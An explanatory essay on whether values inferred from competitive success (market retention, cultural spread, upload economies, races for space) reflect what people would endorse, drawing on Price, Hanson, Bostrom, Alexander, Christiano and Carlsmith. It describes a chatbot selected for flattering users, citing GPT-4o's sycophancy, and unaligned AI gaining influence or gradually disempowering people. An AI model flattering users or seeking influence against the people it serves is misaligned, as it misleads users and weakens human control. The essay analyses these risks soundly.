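# Could competitive selection pressures be mistaken for what an AI was meant to value?

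## Selection, fitness and endorsed values

Value alignment is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make AI systems act on the values people want them to act on. It requires evidence about what those values are, and much of the available evidence is a record of success, such as which products customers kept, which customs outlasted their rivals, and which opinions won over an audience. But variants that multiply faster than others come to dominate a population, whether or not anyone would choose them after thinking about it. A developer who infers values from records of success may therefore build an AI around whatever was good at surviving.

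Suppose a company releases two chatbots that differ only in candour. Given a weak business plan, one points out the weakness and the other praises the plan. After three months, most users of the candid chatbot have left and most users of the flattering one have stayed, so the company drops the candid one and builds its next model on the other. Its managers conclude that people value flattery. They may be right, since some users may want encouragement and would still say so after a week's thought. But the retention figures would be the same even if every user, on learning how the two chatbots worked, would rather have heard the truth. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o is a related real case.

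These terms help keep the two readings apart. *Selection* is a change in a population that happens because something copies, funds or keeps some variants more than others; here the company does this by following its users. *Fitness* is how strongly a variant tends to increase its share of the population, and it does not measure the variant's worth. *Endorsed values* are the values people would stand by after informed reflection. *Intended values* are the ones an AI's developers or principals (the people it acts for) meant it to have. They can differ from endorsed values, for instance when a company means its chatbot above all to sell subscriptions. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, as retention is for usefulness. An *extrapolation procedure* is any method that starts from people's present values and computes what they would value with more knowledge, time or discussion.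 The company ran no such procedure, but it treated the result of selection as if reflection had produced it.

### What selection needs

The managers never set out to breed flatterers, but selection doesn't require that they did, or that the chatbot wants to spread. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Selection doesn't require genes, because cultural inheritance also satisfies the last condition. It doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one of them divides faster.

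One of Lewontin's examples of selection involves molecules rather than organisms. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules into a solution with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced mutants. With a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage without wanting anything, and only while the chemical was present.

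Because fitness depends on conditions, it is a poor measure of worth. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for much of the confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if his hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that colour red snow.

Lewontin's conditions mention no particular kind of thing, so selection can act on several kinds at once. In competition around AI, three levels matter:

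- AI systems. Developers copy and fund some models and shelve others. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines a program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants, and finds it unhelpful to credit the programs with intentions.
- Firms. Customers and investors keep some companies going and let others fail. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, took a general definition of selection from the evolutionary theorist George Price and carried it over to social units.
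- Values. People pick them up from one another by imitation, teaching and argument, and some values gain adherents faster than others.

Selection can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies inside the cell and displaces the normal particle, but any mould left with only the mutant dies. Similarly, flattery might win every comparison between versions of a model but lose the firm its business clients, who can't use a product that approves of everything. A developer who compared only models would report that flattery wins, while one who compared firms would report that it loses. This conflict is some reason to distrust the step from "wins" to "people value it".

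### Where fitness can pass for value

The chatbot managers infer values from market success, which requires an assumption about how well people choose. The usual defence, which has some merit, is that choices are better evidence than talk, because people say they want candour and then pay for praise. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reports that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. A user who stays with the flattering chatbot could want praise, or could want the truth but have a weakness for praise. More retention data won't show which is true without an account of which choices are mistakes.

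Building products around the proxy can widen the gap. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the law in a very simple model, $M = G + \xi$, where the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law holds only very weakly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$ among the top scorers, and selecting harder does damage. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising the proxy stays useful when the goal has the thicker tail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates imperfect correlation, as in drafting basketball players on height alone, from the worse case in which optimisation leaves the range where the correlation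 held. User approval may track helpfulness well enough among ordinary chatbots but not among models that a firm has selected for approval many times.

Norms have spread through armies, birth rates and wealth as well as through reflection. A developer who distrusts its own parochial opinions could therefore also misread history, if it takes the direction moral opinion has moved over the centuries as a sign of where reflection leads. Huxley made a related point against the evolutionary moralists of his day, writing that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", because evolution produced the immoral sentiments as well as the moral ones.

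It would also be a mistake to dismiss every value that selection has favoured. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) treats basic values as substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. If that origin disqualified a value, people would have very few values left to reflect with. In a comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the writer Wei Dai suggests that present standards of good reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up in living standards. If so, a norm can spread by force and still be one that people would endorse. Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants people's thinking about what they value kept separate from their competition for power,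 but he too considers competition a useful sanity check on that thinking. The fact that a norm spread through competition therefore doesn't settle whether it is a good one, and the developer has to judge it on other grounds.

Mistaking the effects of selection for endorsed values is hardest to notice in an extrapolation procedure, because the developer is trying to do the right thing. Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. One way to work that out would be to simulate a thousand people arguing for a century and adopt the views most of them hold at the end. But a view can win that final count without better arguments if its holders recruit harder or never concede, or if the program gives more running time to its most active participants. A defender could reply that reflection just consists of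 winning people over under good conditions. That describes some runs of the simulation but not others, and both kinds can end with the same count. Telling them apart requires measuring how much each cause contributed to the change in opinion.

### The Price equation

George Price was a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he came to evolutionary theory, and the equation that carries his name makes a split of this kind. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, each member $i$ of a population has a trait value $z_i$ and makes up a share $q_i$ of the whole. Its descendants make up a share $q_i'$ of the population one round later. (For a value, the "descendant" may be the same person a year on.) Relative fitness is the growth of that share, $w_i = q_i'/q_i$, and it averages 1 by construction. Write $\Delta z_i$ for the difference between a member's trait and its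 descendants'. The change in the population's average is then

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The equation follows from writing the new average as the sum of $q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i)$ over all members and subtracting the old average, the sum of $q_i z_i$. The part containing $\Delta z_i$ is the second term. The rest is $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \mathrm{E}(z)$, which equals the covariance because $w$ averages 1.

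The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference to copying. The other term, transmission, is the average amount by which descendants differ from their ancestors, weighted by fitness. It includes changes of mind, copying errors and anything else that alters a trait between rounds.

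The equation predicts nothing, since it follows from the definitions alone. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to hear. He seems right here, because the problem with the simulated debate was that nobody had said which part of a change counts as selection, and saying so doesn't require a prediction.

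In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, half value leisure ($z = 1$) and half do not ($z = 0$). Those who value leisure have a fitness of 1.0 and the others 1.1, perhaps because they spend their spare hours getting copied. Mean fitness is 1.05, and dividing by it gives relative fitnesses of 0.952 and 1.048. The selection term is $0.5 \times 0.952 - 0.5 = -0.024$, and the transmission term is zero because no agent changes its mind. The share of agents who value leisure therefore falls from 0.500 to 0.476 in one round. If the fitnesses stay the same, the share is 0.278 after ten rounds, 0.084 after 25 and below 0.01 after 50, even though no agent has been given a reason against valuing leisure.

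Now let every agent leave the same number of copies, and let an argument persuade five of the 50 leisure-lovers to give leisure up. The selection term is zero, transmission is $-5/100$, and the share falls to 0.450. The two forces can also oppose each other. Suppose copying favours leisure by 1.1 to 1.0 while the argument again converts one leisure-lover in ten:

| One round, starting from 0.500 | Selection | Transmission | New leisure share |
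|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure-lovers copy less, no one is persuaded | −0.024 | 0 | 0.476 |
| Equal copying, five are persuaded | 0 | −0.050 | 0.450 |
| Leisure-lovers copy more, one in ten is persuaded | +0.024 | −0.052 | 0.471 |

From the averages alone, the top and bottom rows would look like nearly the same event. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, found the same thing in longer simulations with 1,000 singers, 20 generations, and five teachers for every learner. Songs grew simpler along almost identical curves whether learners preferred teachers with simple songs, picked teachers at random and forgot some details, or preferred teachers with complex songs and forgot even more.

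The transmission term can include changes that reflection did not produce. It would still be −0.050 if the five agents had seen a clever advertisement or misremembered what they used to care about. Nettle describes an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas that measured both selection and transmission in stories, recording which ones people chose to read and how people altered them in retelling. Both favoured disgusting content. Treating the whole term as noise would also be a mistake. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* comes close to doing this when it applies the equation to online communities and labels the transmission term "stochastic". In a community that argues about its rules, that label would also cover changes produced by persuasion.

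The split also depends on what one counts as the population. In the middle row of the table, the members were agents. If the members are instead the views held by agents, the leisure view goes from 50 copies to 45 while its rival goes from 50 to 55. Their relative fitnesses are 0.9 and 1.1, the covariance is −0.050, and the transmission term is zero, so the same five conversions now count entirely as selection. Anyone who says that selection did or didn't drive a change in values therefore has to specify the population first.

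Even this may be too neat for real discussion. Nettle imagines one person suggesting a theory, a second drafting a paper on it, the first spotting a flaw in the draft and the second revising it. Neither person's version of the theory is the other's ancestor, so neither has a fitness that anyone could count. He also gives the example of populist policies that appeal on first hearing but collapse under sustained argument. Their fitness is high if measured by first impressions and low if measured by how well they survive scrutiny, and whether they spread depends on the ratio of reasoned conversations to sound-bites in the network. In a simulated deliberation, the designer sets that ratio.

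## Malthusian arguments: copying until income reaches subsistence

In the leisure example, agents who valued leisure lost ground because the others copied themselves slightly faster, but nobody became poor. Malthusian arguments hold that if copying is cheap enough, it continues until average income only just pays for a copy's upkeep. By then, a mind can't afford any taste that doesn't help it earn its keep. The name comes from the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the poor could never permanently escape poverty because more of their children would survive in better times, leaving more mouths to feed.

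### Why the forecast failed for humans

Average income is output divided by population, so it rises only while output grows faster than population. Malthus expected population to grow faster. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts population growth at just over 1 percent a year and economic growth at about 3 percent, so average income grows by nearly 2 percent a year.

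Biology limits how fast the human population can grow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. People's preferences slow growth further. Bostrom (2004) notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but few men do. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's dispositions evolved under older conditions and don't maximise fitness under present ones.

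Fertility has kept falling. James's *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (2026) puts the current figure at about 2.2. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated in August 2026 that world fertility may drop below replacement level this year and that population will peak at about 9 billion in 2056. The United Nations had forecast a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. According to *新研究* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), the two economists found a downward trend in 219 countries and territories and no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. Fertility is falling in rich and poor societies, in conservative and liberal ones, and across different religions.

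Malthus could still be right in the long run. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worried that small minorities who want very large families might eventually dominate. The standard example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and has averaged about nine children per family. Such a sect grows as long as more than two of the nine children stay in it. If half stay, it multiplies by 2.25 each generation, and a sect that began as one person in 10,000 would match a stable outside population in about eleven generations. Bostrom cites studies that found a genetic influence on fertility, and he expects that if society stayed as it is now, people would evolve a stronger wish for children or an aversion to contraception.

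But society keeps changing, and eleven generations is nearly three centuries. In the Price equation, the selection term for the wish for a large family is positive, because people who have that wish tend to leave more descendants. The transmission term has been negative, because children have wanted fewer children than their parents did, and so far it has been the larger of the two. Six decades of falling fertility show that a norm can spread against selection as long as people adopt it faster than differences in family size reduce it. They can't show that this will last, because they cover fewer than three generations and a national average can hide a small sect that is growing fast.

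### Minds that copy themselves

An upload would be a working software model of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan. Uploads could escape the limits that kept Malthus's prediction from coming true. A copy would start as an adult with the original's skills and values, ready to work at once. Because it would start with the same values, copying would add almost nothing to the transmission term, and selection would meet much less resistance.

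Suppose the number of copies doubles every month while output doubles every year. After $t$ months, output per copy has changed by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{t/12}}{2^{t}} = 2^{-11t/12}.$$

After a year there are 4,096 times as many copies sharing twice the output, so each has 1/2,048 of what it had. Income would stop falling before then, when it reached subsistence. If it began at 100 times subsistence, this would take a little over seven months, and from then on the population could grow only as fast as output. Space colonisation would not help for long. Bostrom points out that even expansion at the speed of light increases resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying increases the population exponentially.

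The Malthusian argument depends mostly on the assumed growth rates, and the copies would presumably add to output. Hanson expects an upload economy to double at least monthly, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. If the number of copies and output both doubled monthly, output per copy would not change. So the argument needs a reason why the number of copies would grow faster than output whenever a copy can earn more than it costs to run.

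### Hanson's upload economy

Hanson argues that the labour market would give uploads a reason to copy themselves even if they didn't care whether there were more of them. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. The copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She therefore keeps agreeing for as long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum. Even if most lawyers refuse such offers, a few who accept are enough to pull wages down to about the lowest that any of them will take. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of a single upload.

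Her values would spread along with her skills. Falling wages favour capable people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders would speed this up by seeking them out as the most likely to repay. Hanson expects the winners to drop any "frills" that don't raise long-term productivity. They would regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and they would rarely raise children, because ready-made adults are cheaper. Uploads who copied themselves recklessly for the love of it would become numerous at first, but would then lose wealth and numbers to lineages that copied, trained and rested only as much as was profitable.

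Hanson's book about such uploads, *The Age of Em* (2016), calls them "ems" and keeps the main result. In a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib, wages fall to near the full cost of the hardware, provided that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that ems don't organise to avoid competing. An em's standard of living would depend on how far above that cost wages stayed. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50. At that wage, an em could spend a third of its income on things other than staying alive.

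Suppose a developer surveyed this economy to learn what people value and gave each mind one vote. Hanson thinks copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs, so most votes would come from copies of people whom lenders had picked for their willingness to work for little. Their answers could be sincere and survive any amount of reflection, since those people may have loved work before anyone copied them. But their majority would still be a result of copying, and a survey that counted each original person once might give the opposite result.

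### Why Hanson finds this less bad than his critics do

Hanson says people keep asking him why a future of trillions of ems near subsistence doesn't horrify him. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replies that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. Ems might also escape much of what makes human poverty hard. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about a later book by Bostrom, Hanson notes that ems need not feel pain, hunger or cold, and that their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another commenter objects that ems who cared about such comforts would lose to ems who cared only about the job. Hanson concedes this for comforts that distract from work, but the objection doesn't apply to other comforts.

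He also puts great weight on civilisation's chances of lasting. When Caplan asked him to rate futures, Hanson gave 2 out of 10 to humans carrying on without AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to reaching the em era. He took off only a tenth of a point if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, however many ems there were. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm when the total is enormous. They still disagree about whether more ems can make up for the loss of humanity, which economic forecasts can't settle.

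Hanson's most general defence is about values. Foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial society, so he asks people tempted to reject the em era to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that natural selection shaped present human preferences too, and he accepts modest "value drift" under future competition. That is fair, since being shaped by selection doesn't disqualify our present values either. His advice to consult typical residents is weaker, because the competition that made them typical also left fewer people who would complain. The residents could reliably tell us that they enjoy their lives, but not whether we would endorse a process that replaced other kinds of people with them.

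### A race for unclaimed space

Hanson's colonisation model has selection without a labour market. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), colonists send "seeds" to resource-rich "oases" such as stars, grow there, and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that colonists vary enough, and that the race has lasted long enough, for selection to determine how the colonists at the frontier behave.

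Let a seed travel a distance $x$, and let $T$ be the time from one landing to the next, including the stay at the oasis. The number of surviving seeds that one colony delivers is

$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A},$$

where $R$ is the resources available for seeds, $C$ is the cost of each seed, and $A$ is the number of launches needed for one expected survivor. Colonists at the very front must use the strategy that maximises the speed $x/T$ while keeping $G$ at 1 or more. At that maximum $G$ is exactly 1. If it were higher, some colonists could give up a few surviving offspring for extra speed, pull ahead, and become the new front.

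A colony that can make a million seeds sends them so fast and so far that, on average, only one survives. It keeps nothing back for a long-lasting civilisation at the oasis. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences go on chasing the front. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The result depends heavily on the lack of property rights and on weak coordination. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants. Coordination could prevent the race while the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, he argued, because that region can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows, the speed of light prevents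 it from catching the fastest colonists. He thinks their hard lives could still contain value and happiness.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Hanson's ems remain recognisably human and, in his view, mostly glad to be alive. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom asks whether competition could remove these traits as well. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep going in a good direction because it has produced minds, knowledge and better living conditions. He replies that we would see a record of success even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, because only the remaining planets would have observers. He adds that even if past progress was no accident, the trend could still reverse.

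In the first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to separate mental modules from uploads and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that meet a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload rents an arithmetic module instead of doing its own arithmetic, then rents one for language, and finally hires an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves lose over time to more efficient rivals. The resulting society could be cleverer than anything on Earth today without any part of it being conscious. Bostrom doesn't object to minds made of silicon, because he thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a person. He also admits that human-sized bundles of abilities might prove the most efficient, which would stop the process early, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

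The workers in his second scenario, all work and no fun, stay conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and everything else that people enjoy for its own sake. Those tastes were adaptive for our ancestors, but in a future economy the fittest mind might be one that does repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Evolution produced dancing and poetry even though they look useless, so an optimist could argue that they would survive among uploads too. The usual explanation for them is costly signalling. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because a sick peacock couldn't grow one. Bostrom doubts that signalling would save play or art among uploads. Much signalling serves sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce without sex. They might also have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them,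 much as lenders look at bank statements rather than at a borrower's watch. A display can also use up resources without having any value, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their wealth in public.

Bostrom calls the agents who keep consciousness and such interests *eudaemonic*, and he distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That loss seems worse the more one values lives that never come to exist, so someone who cares mainly about people already alive may find the second outcome tolerable.

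Like Huxley, Bostrom refuses to treat fitness as worth, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than its victims.

### The case for a singleton

If we are heading for such a future, Bostrom sees two ways to avoid it. The first is to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but minds also change by learning, adding new abilities and sharing modules, and nobody could foresee every result of these changes without banning experimentation. Perfect copying also wouldn't help if some of the first uploads already cared only about multiplying.

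He prefers the second way, changing what is fit. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, leaving outsourcing for the tasks where it is most useful. He gives reasons to doubt that a free market would do this on its own. Stronger agents might rob the eudaemonic ones or manipulate the law against them, and eudaemonic agents might themselves change over time. The survival of eudaemonic life is also a public good, so even if many people wanted it, each could leave the others to fund it.

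Bostrom thinks a single country could not sustain the policy for long, because the subsidies would reduce its productivity and more single-minded rivals would overtake it. Selection would then resume between countries. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could keep control. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

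A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Long Views Are Competitive* disputes the premise about rivals for human states. A state that limits its population can spend its surplus above subsistence on war, so competition between states might spread population limits rather than destroy them. This is a fair challenge to the idea that restraint always loses, but it gives less reason to expect art and play to survive, because a state that limited its population and spent the whole surplus on weapons would beat one that spent part of it on music.

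Hanson objects to using a singleton as the remedy. He argues on Overcoming Bias that competition at the largest scale has been the only robust cure for systems that decay or destroy themselves, and that a single ruler might also block expansion into space. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He claims only that nobody knows enough to be confident that the default course is good, not that either of his scenarios is the default. A singleton would also have to know which traits to subsidise. If it inferred this from which traits had spread, it would make permanent the mistake it was meant to correct.

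### How far the premises hold

Nobody has made an upload, but AI systems already allow a partial test of the premise that copying is free. Copying an AI system is quick, but each running copy needs hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. It also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for thirteen times as many copies after a year. If output doubled over the same year, output per copy would fall 6.5-fold. That is far less than 2,048-fold, but it would still bring an income well above subsistence down to that level within a few years.

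These agents own nothing, so any fall in wages would hurt humans first. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing can do all valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. That cost is unrelated to what a human needs to eat. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, contrasts the same possibility with two centuries in which wages rose alongside automation. That record is reassuring only if human labour stays scarce, and cheap copying would end that scarcity.

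The argument fails if reproduction is limited. Bostrom himself writes that uploads could quickly bring about a Malthusian state "unless reproduction were limited". Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another country made them, and that people might copy themselves in secret anyway. He preferred to tax uploads and pay those who lost out. Some participants in *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving each family of copies one vote and one basic income, however large it grew, so that a family that copied too much would impoverish only itself. Others replied that somebody would have to enforce the rule against stronger families, which would again require a singleton. A weaker authority might be enough if it controlled the supply of chips, since every copy needs them.

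How a fall in wages would affect people already alive depends on property rights. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. Hanson argued in 1994 that people could similarly benefit if they spread their assets widely beforehand. Both arguments assume that people own enough to live on and that the owners of the new workforce don't take it from them. Hanson thinks revolt is unlikely if uploads live and trade among humans, and he compares such a revolt to short people rising up against the tall. Bostrom's worry about slow changes in the law is harder to dismiss, since legislation can transfer property without a revolt.

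Even with secure property, eudaemonic agents would lose their share of the world's wealth if they spent more than their rivals. A lineage that earned the same returns as everyone else but spent an extra 1 percent of its wealth each month on music would have 89 percent of a fully thrifty rival's wealth after one year and 30 percent after ten. It could avoid this by saving now and enjoying itself later. Carl Shulman made this argument on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) about space colonists, who would expand at almost full speed and turn to happy lives only once there were no more reachable galaxies to settle. His argument is one form of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy. Hanson agreed in a comment that patience could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

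## Can good values keep up with competitors?

Shulman's patient colonists could keep their share of space only if caring about happy lives didn't put them at a disadvantage in the race to settle it. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that in a hard enough competition, caring about anything except winning is a disadvantage. He used the name Moloch, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for situations in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest must copy them or fail. Once everyone has given it up, they have all lost what they valued and no one is ahead.

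In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging and has more offspring than the others, and after some generations the island has no artists. In another example, the people of an imaginary country give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. They all hate it, but custom obliges them to kill anyone who stops or who won't join in the killing.

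Alexander lists four things that have limited the damage so far. Resources have sometimes been plentiful, bodies have limits (a starved slave does little work), firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all of these except coordination. For example, a coffee plantation with coffee-picking robots no longer has to offer terms that human pickers will accept. *Moloch Hasn't Won* argues more generally that anyone who optimises for one thing and is indifferent to another works against the second whenever doing so uses resources, unless the two happen to be linked.

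*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish. A little public spirit might be enough to end the electric shocks, since everyone wants them to end. It would help the rats less, because slightly less selfish rats that make art would still leave fewer offspring than rats that forage constantly.

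In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Alexander's essay doesn't properly separate two problems. The first is competition that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, both countries would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, so both have a reason to sign a treaty if each can trust the other to keep it. Carlsmith is optimistic about solving many such cases, partly because better technology may make coordination easier. The second is competition that favours some values over others even when nobody wastes anything. If the foraging rats never cared about art, for example, the artists can't offer them a treaty that would benefit both sides.

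The difference matters to a developer trying to learn what people value. Anyone who asked the citizens about the electric shocks would learn that they hate the shocks. But the surviving rats could sincerely say that art is a waste of time.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a condition under which competition would not favour bad values. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one and capture about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they could later use however they chose. The name comes from game theory. In some games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if moving second.

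Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian competing against an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources and defend them in the same way. They differ only at the end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the AI makes paperclips.

The assumption doesn't require humans to do the work themselves. Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly be uncompetitive in the long run, but he separates the work from the values that direct it. A parent who can't fight can still hire a security guard to protect the children. If AI workers could serve human values equally faithfully, people might lose their jobs while their values kept their influence. But even after engineers had solved the technical problem of pointing AI at a goal, other competitive pressures could put good values at a disadvantage. Carlsmith considers this the clearest way to state the worry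 about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems.

If the assumption held exactly, each set of values would keep roughly the share of influence it started with. An AI that took its values from the survivors would then recover the values people began with, weighted by how much power each person had. Those values might be bad, but selection would not have made them worse. So each way the assumption fails is also a way the survivors could mislead an observer.

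Christiano adopted the strategy-stealing assumption for the sake of argument and doesn't think it is bound to hold. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, such as caring too little about the distant future, and that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano answered that the user needs only a simple wish, such as for the AI to acquire influence and leave the user in control of it, and the AI could work out the rest. He conceded, though, that many people might not compete at all and instead entrust what they own to an unaligned AI because it looked promising.

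### Where copying fails

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a set of values he calls "locust-like". Locusts want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no other use for those resources. Suppose burning a whole galaxy lets colonists reach the next one 1 percent sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both rather keep the galaxy, and they could agree with each other not to burn it. The locusts would burn it and reach the next galaxy first. No agreement could persuade them to slow down, because consuming resources as fast as possible is what they want.

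He admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he was free to search all possible values for the one that would gain most from waste, and nobody has to build an agent like that. But he also suspects there is gradual pressure toward such values. Agents who start to value money or growth for its own sake may gain an edge over agents who treat it as a means, even in a population that started with no locusts.

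Most of Carlsmith's other cases are more familiar. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying or stealing. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which would matter to a good agent but not to its rival. He points out that the success of liberal democracies, which some people find comforting, comes from a hundred years of history that covers few of the possible political strategies. Good agents may also have to protect frail biological humans, while a rival that cares about nobody can put all its resources into competing.

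Preventing value drift is a less obvious handicap. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check each new design before handing over power, so an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can upgrade sooner. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt, whatever their merits.

Finally, agents who don't stop to reflect may win. Suppose the fastest way to expand causes a great deal of suffering. One agent notices this and hesitates. Another would be appalled if it considered the suffering, but it never does, so it takes the lead. This is probably the most troubling case for anyone who wants to build an AI around endorsed values, because the winner would reject its own values if it thought about them.

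A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these handicaps could also affect bad agents. A cruel regime can have taboos, and a paperclip-maker may be held back by concern for its paperclips. Carlsmith agreed that a constraint is a disadvantage only against rivals who lack it. He also doubts that competitiveness has a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. The list therefore gives reasons to expect that good values would lose to some possible rivals, but it doesn't establish that they generally lose. How much this matters depends on which rivals actually appear.

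### Competing now and spending later

Shulman proposed that space colonists put off acting on their own values until the competition was over, and any far-sighted agent could do the same. If every agent could do this, competition would stop shaping values, because what an agent ultimately wanted would no longer affect how well it competed.

The plan works only if the agent still has the same values when the time comes to spend. Some people give money to charity while they are young because they fear they will later stop wanting to. An AI might be able to copy itself exactly, which would help, but it might also have to redesign its own mind many times to keep up, and each redesign could change its values. Preventing this takes effort that a careless rival can put into competing instead, so competition could keep selecting among values even when every agent is clever and patient.

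Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that people have less room for choice the further ahead they look. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love without eating. A firm with slightly high costs will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. He concludes that people who care about the distant future should think harder about how to win competitions, including by cooperating.

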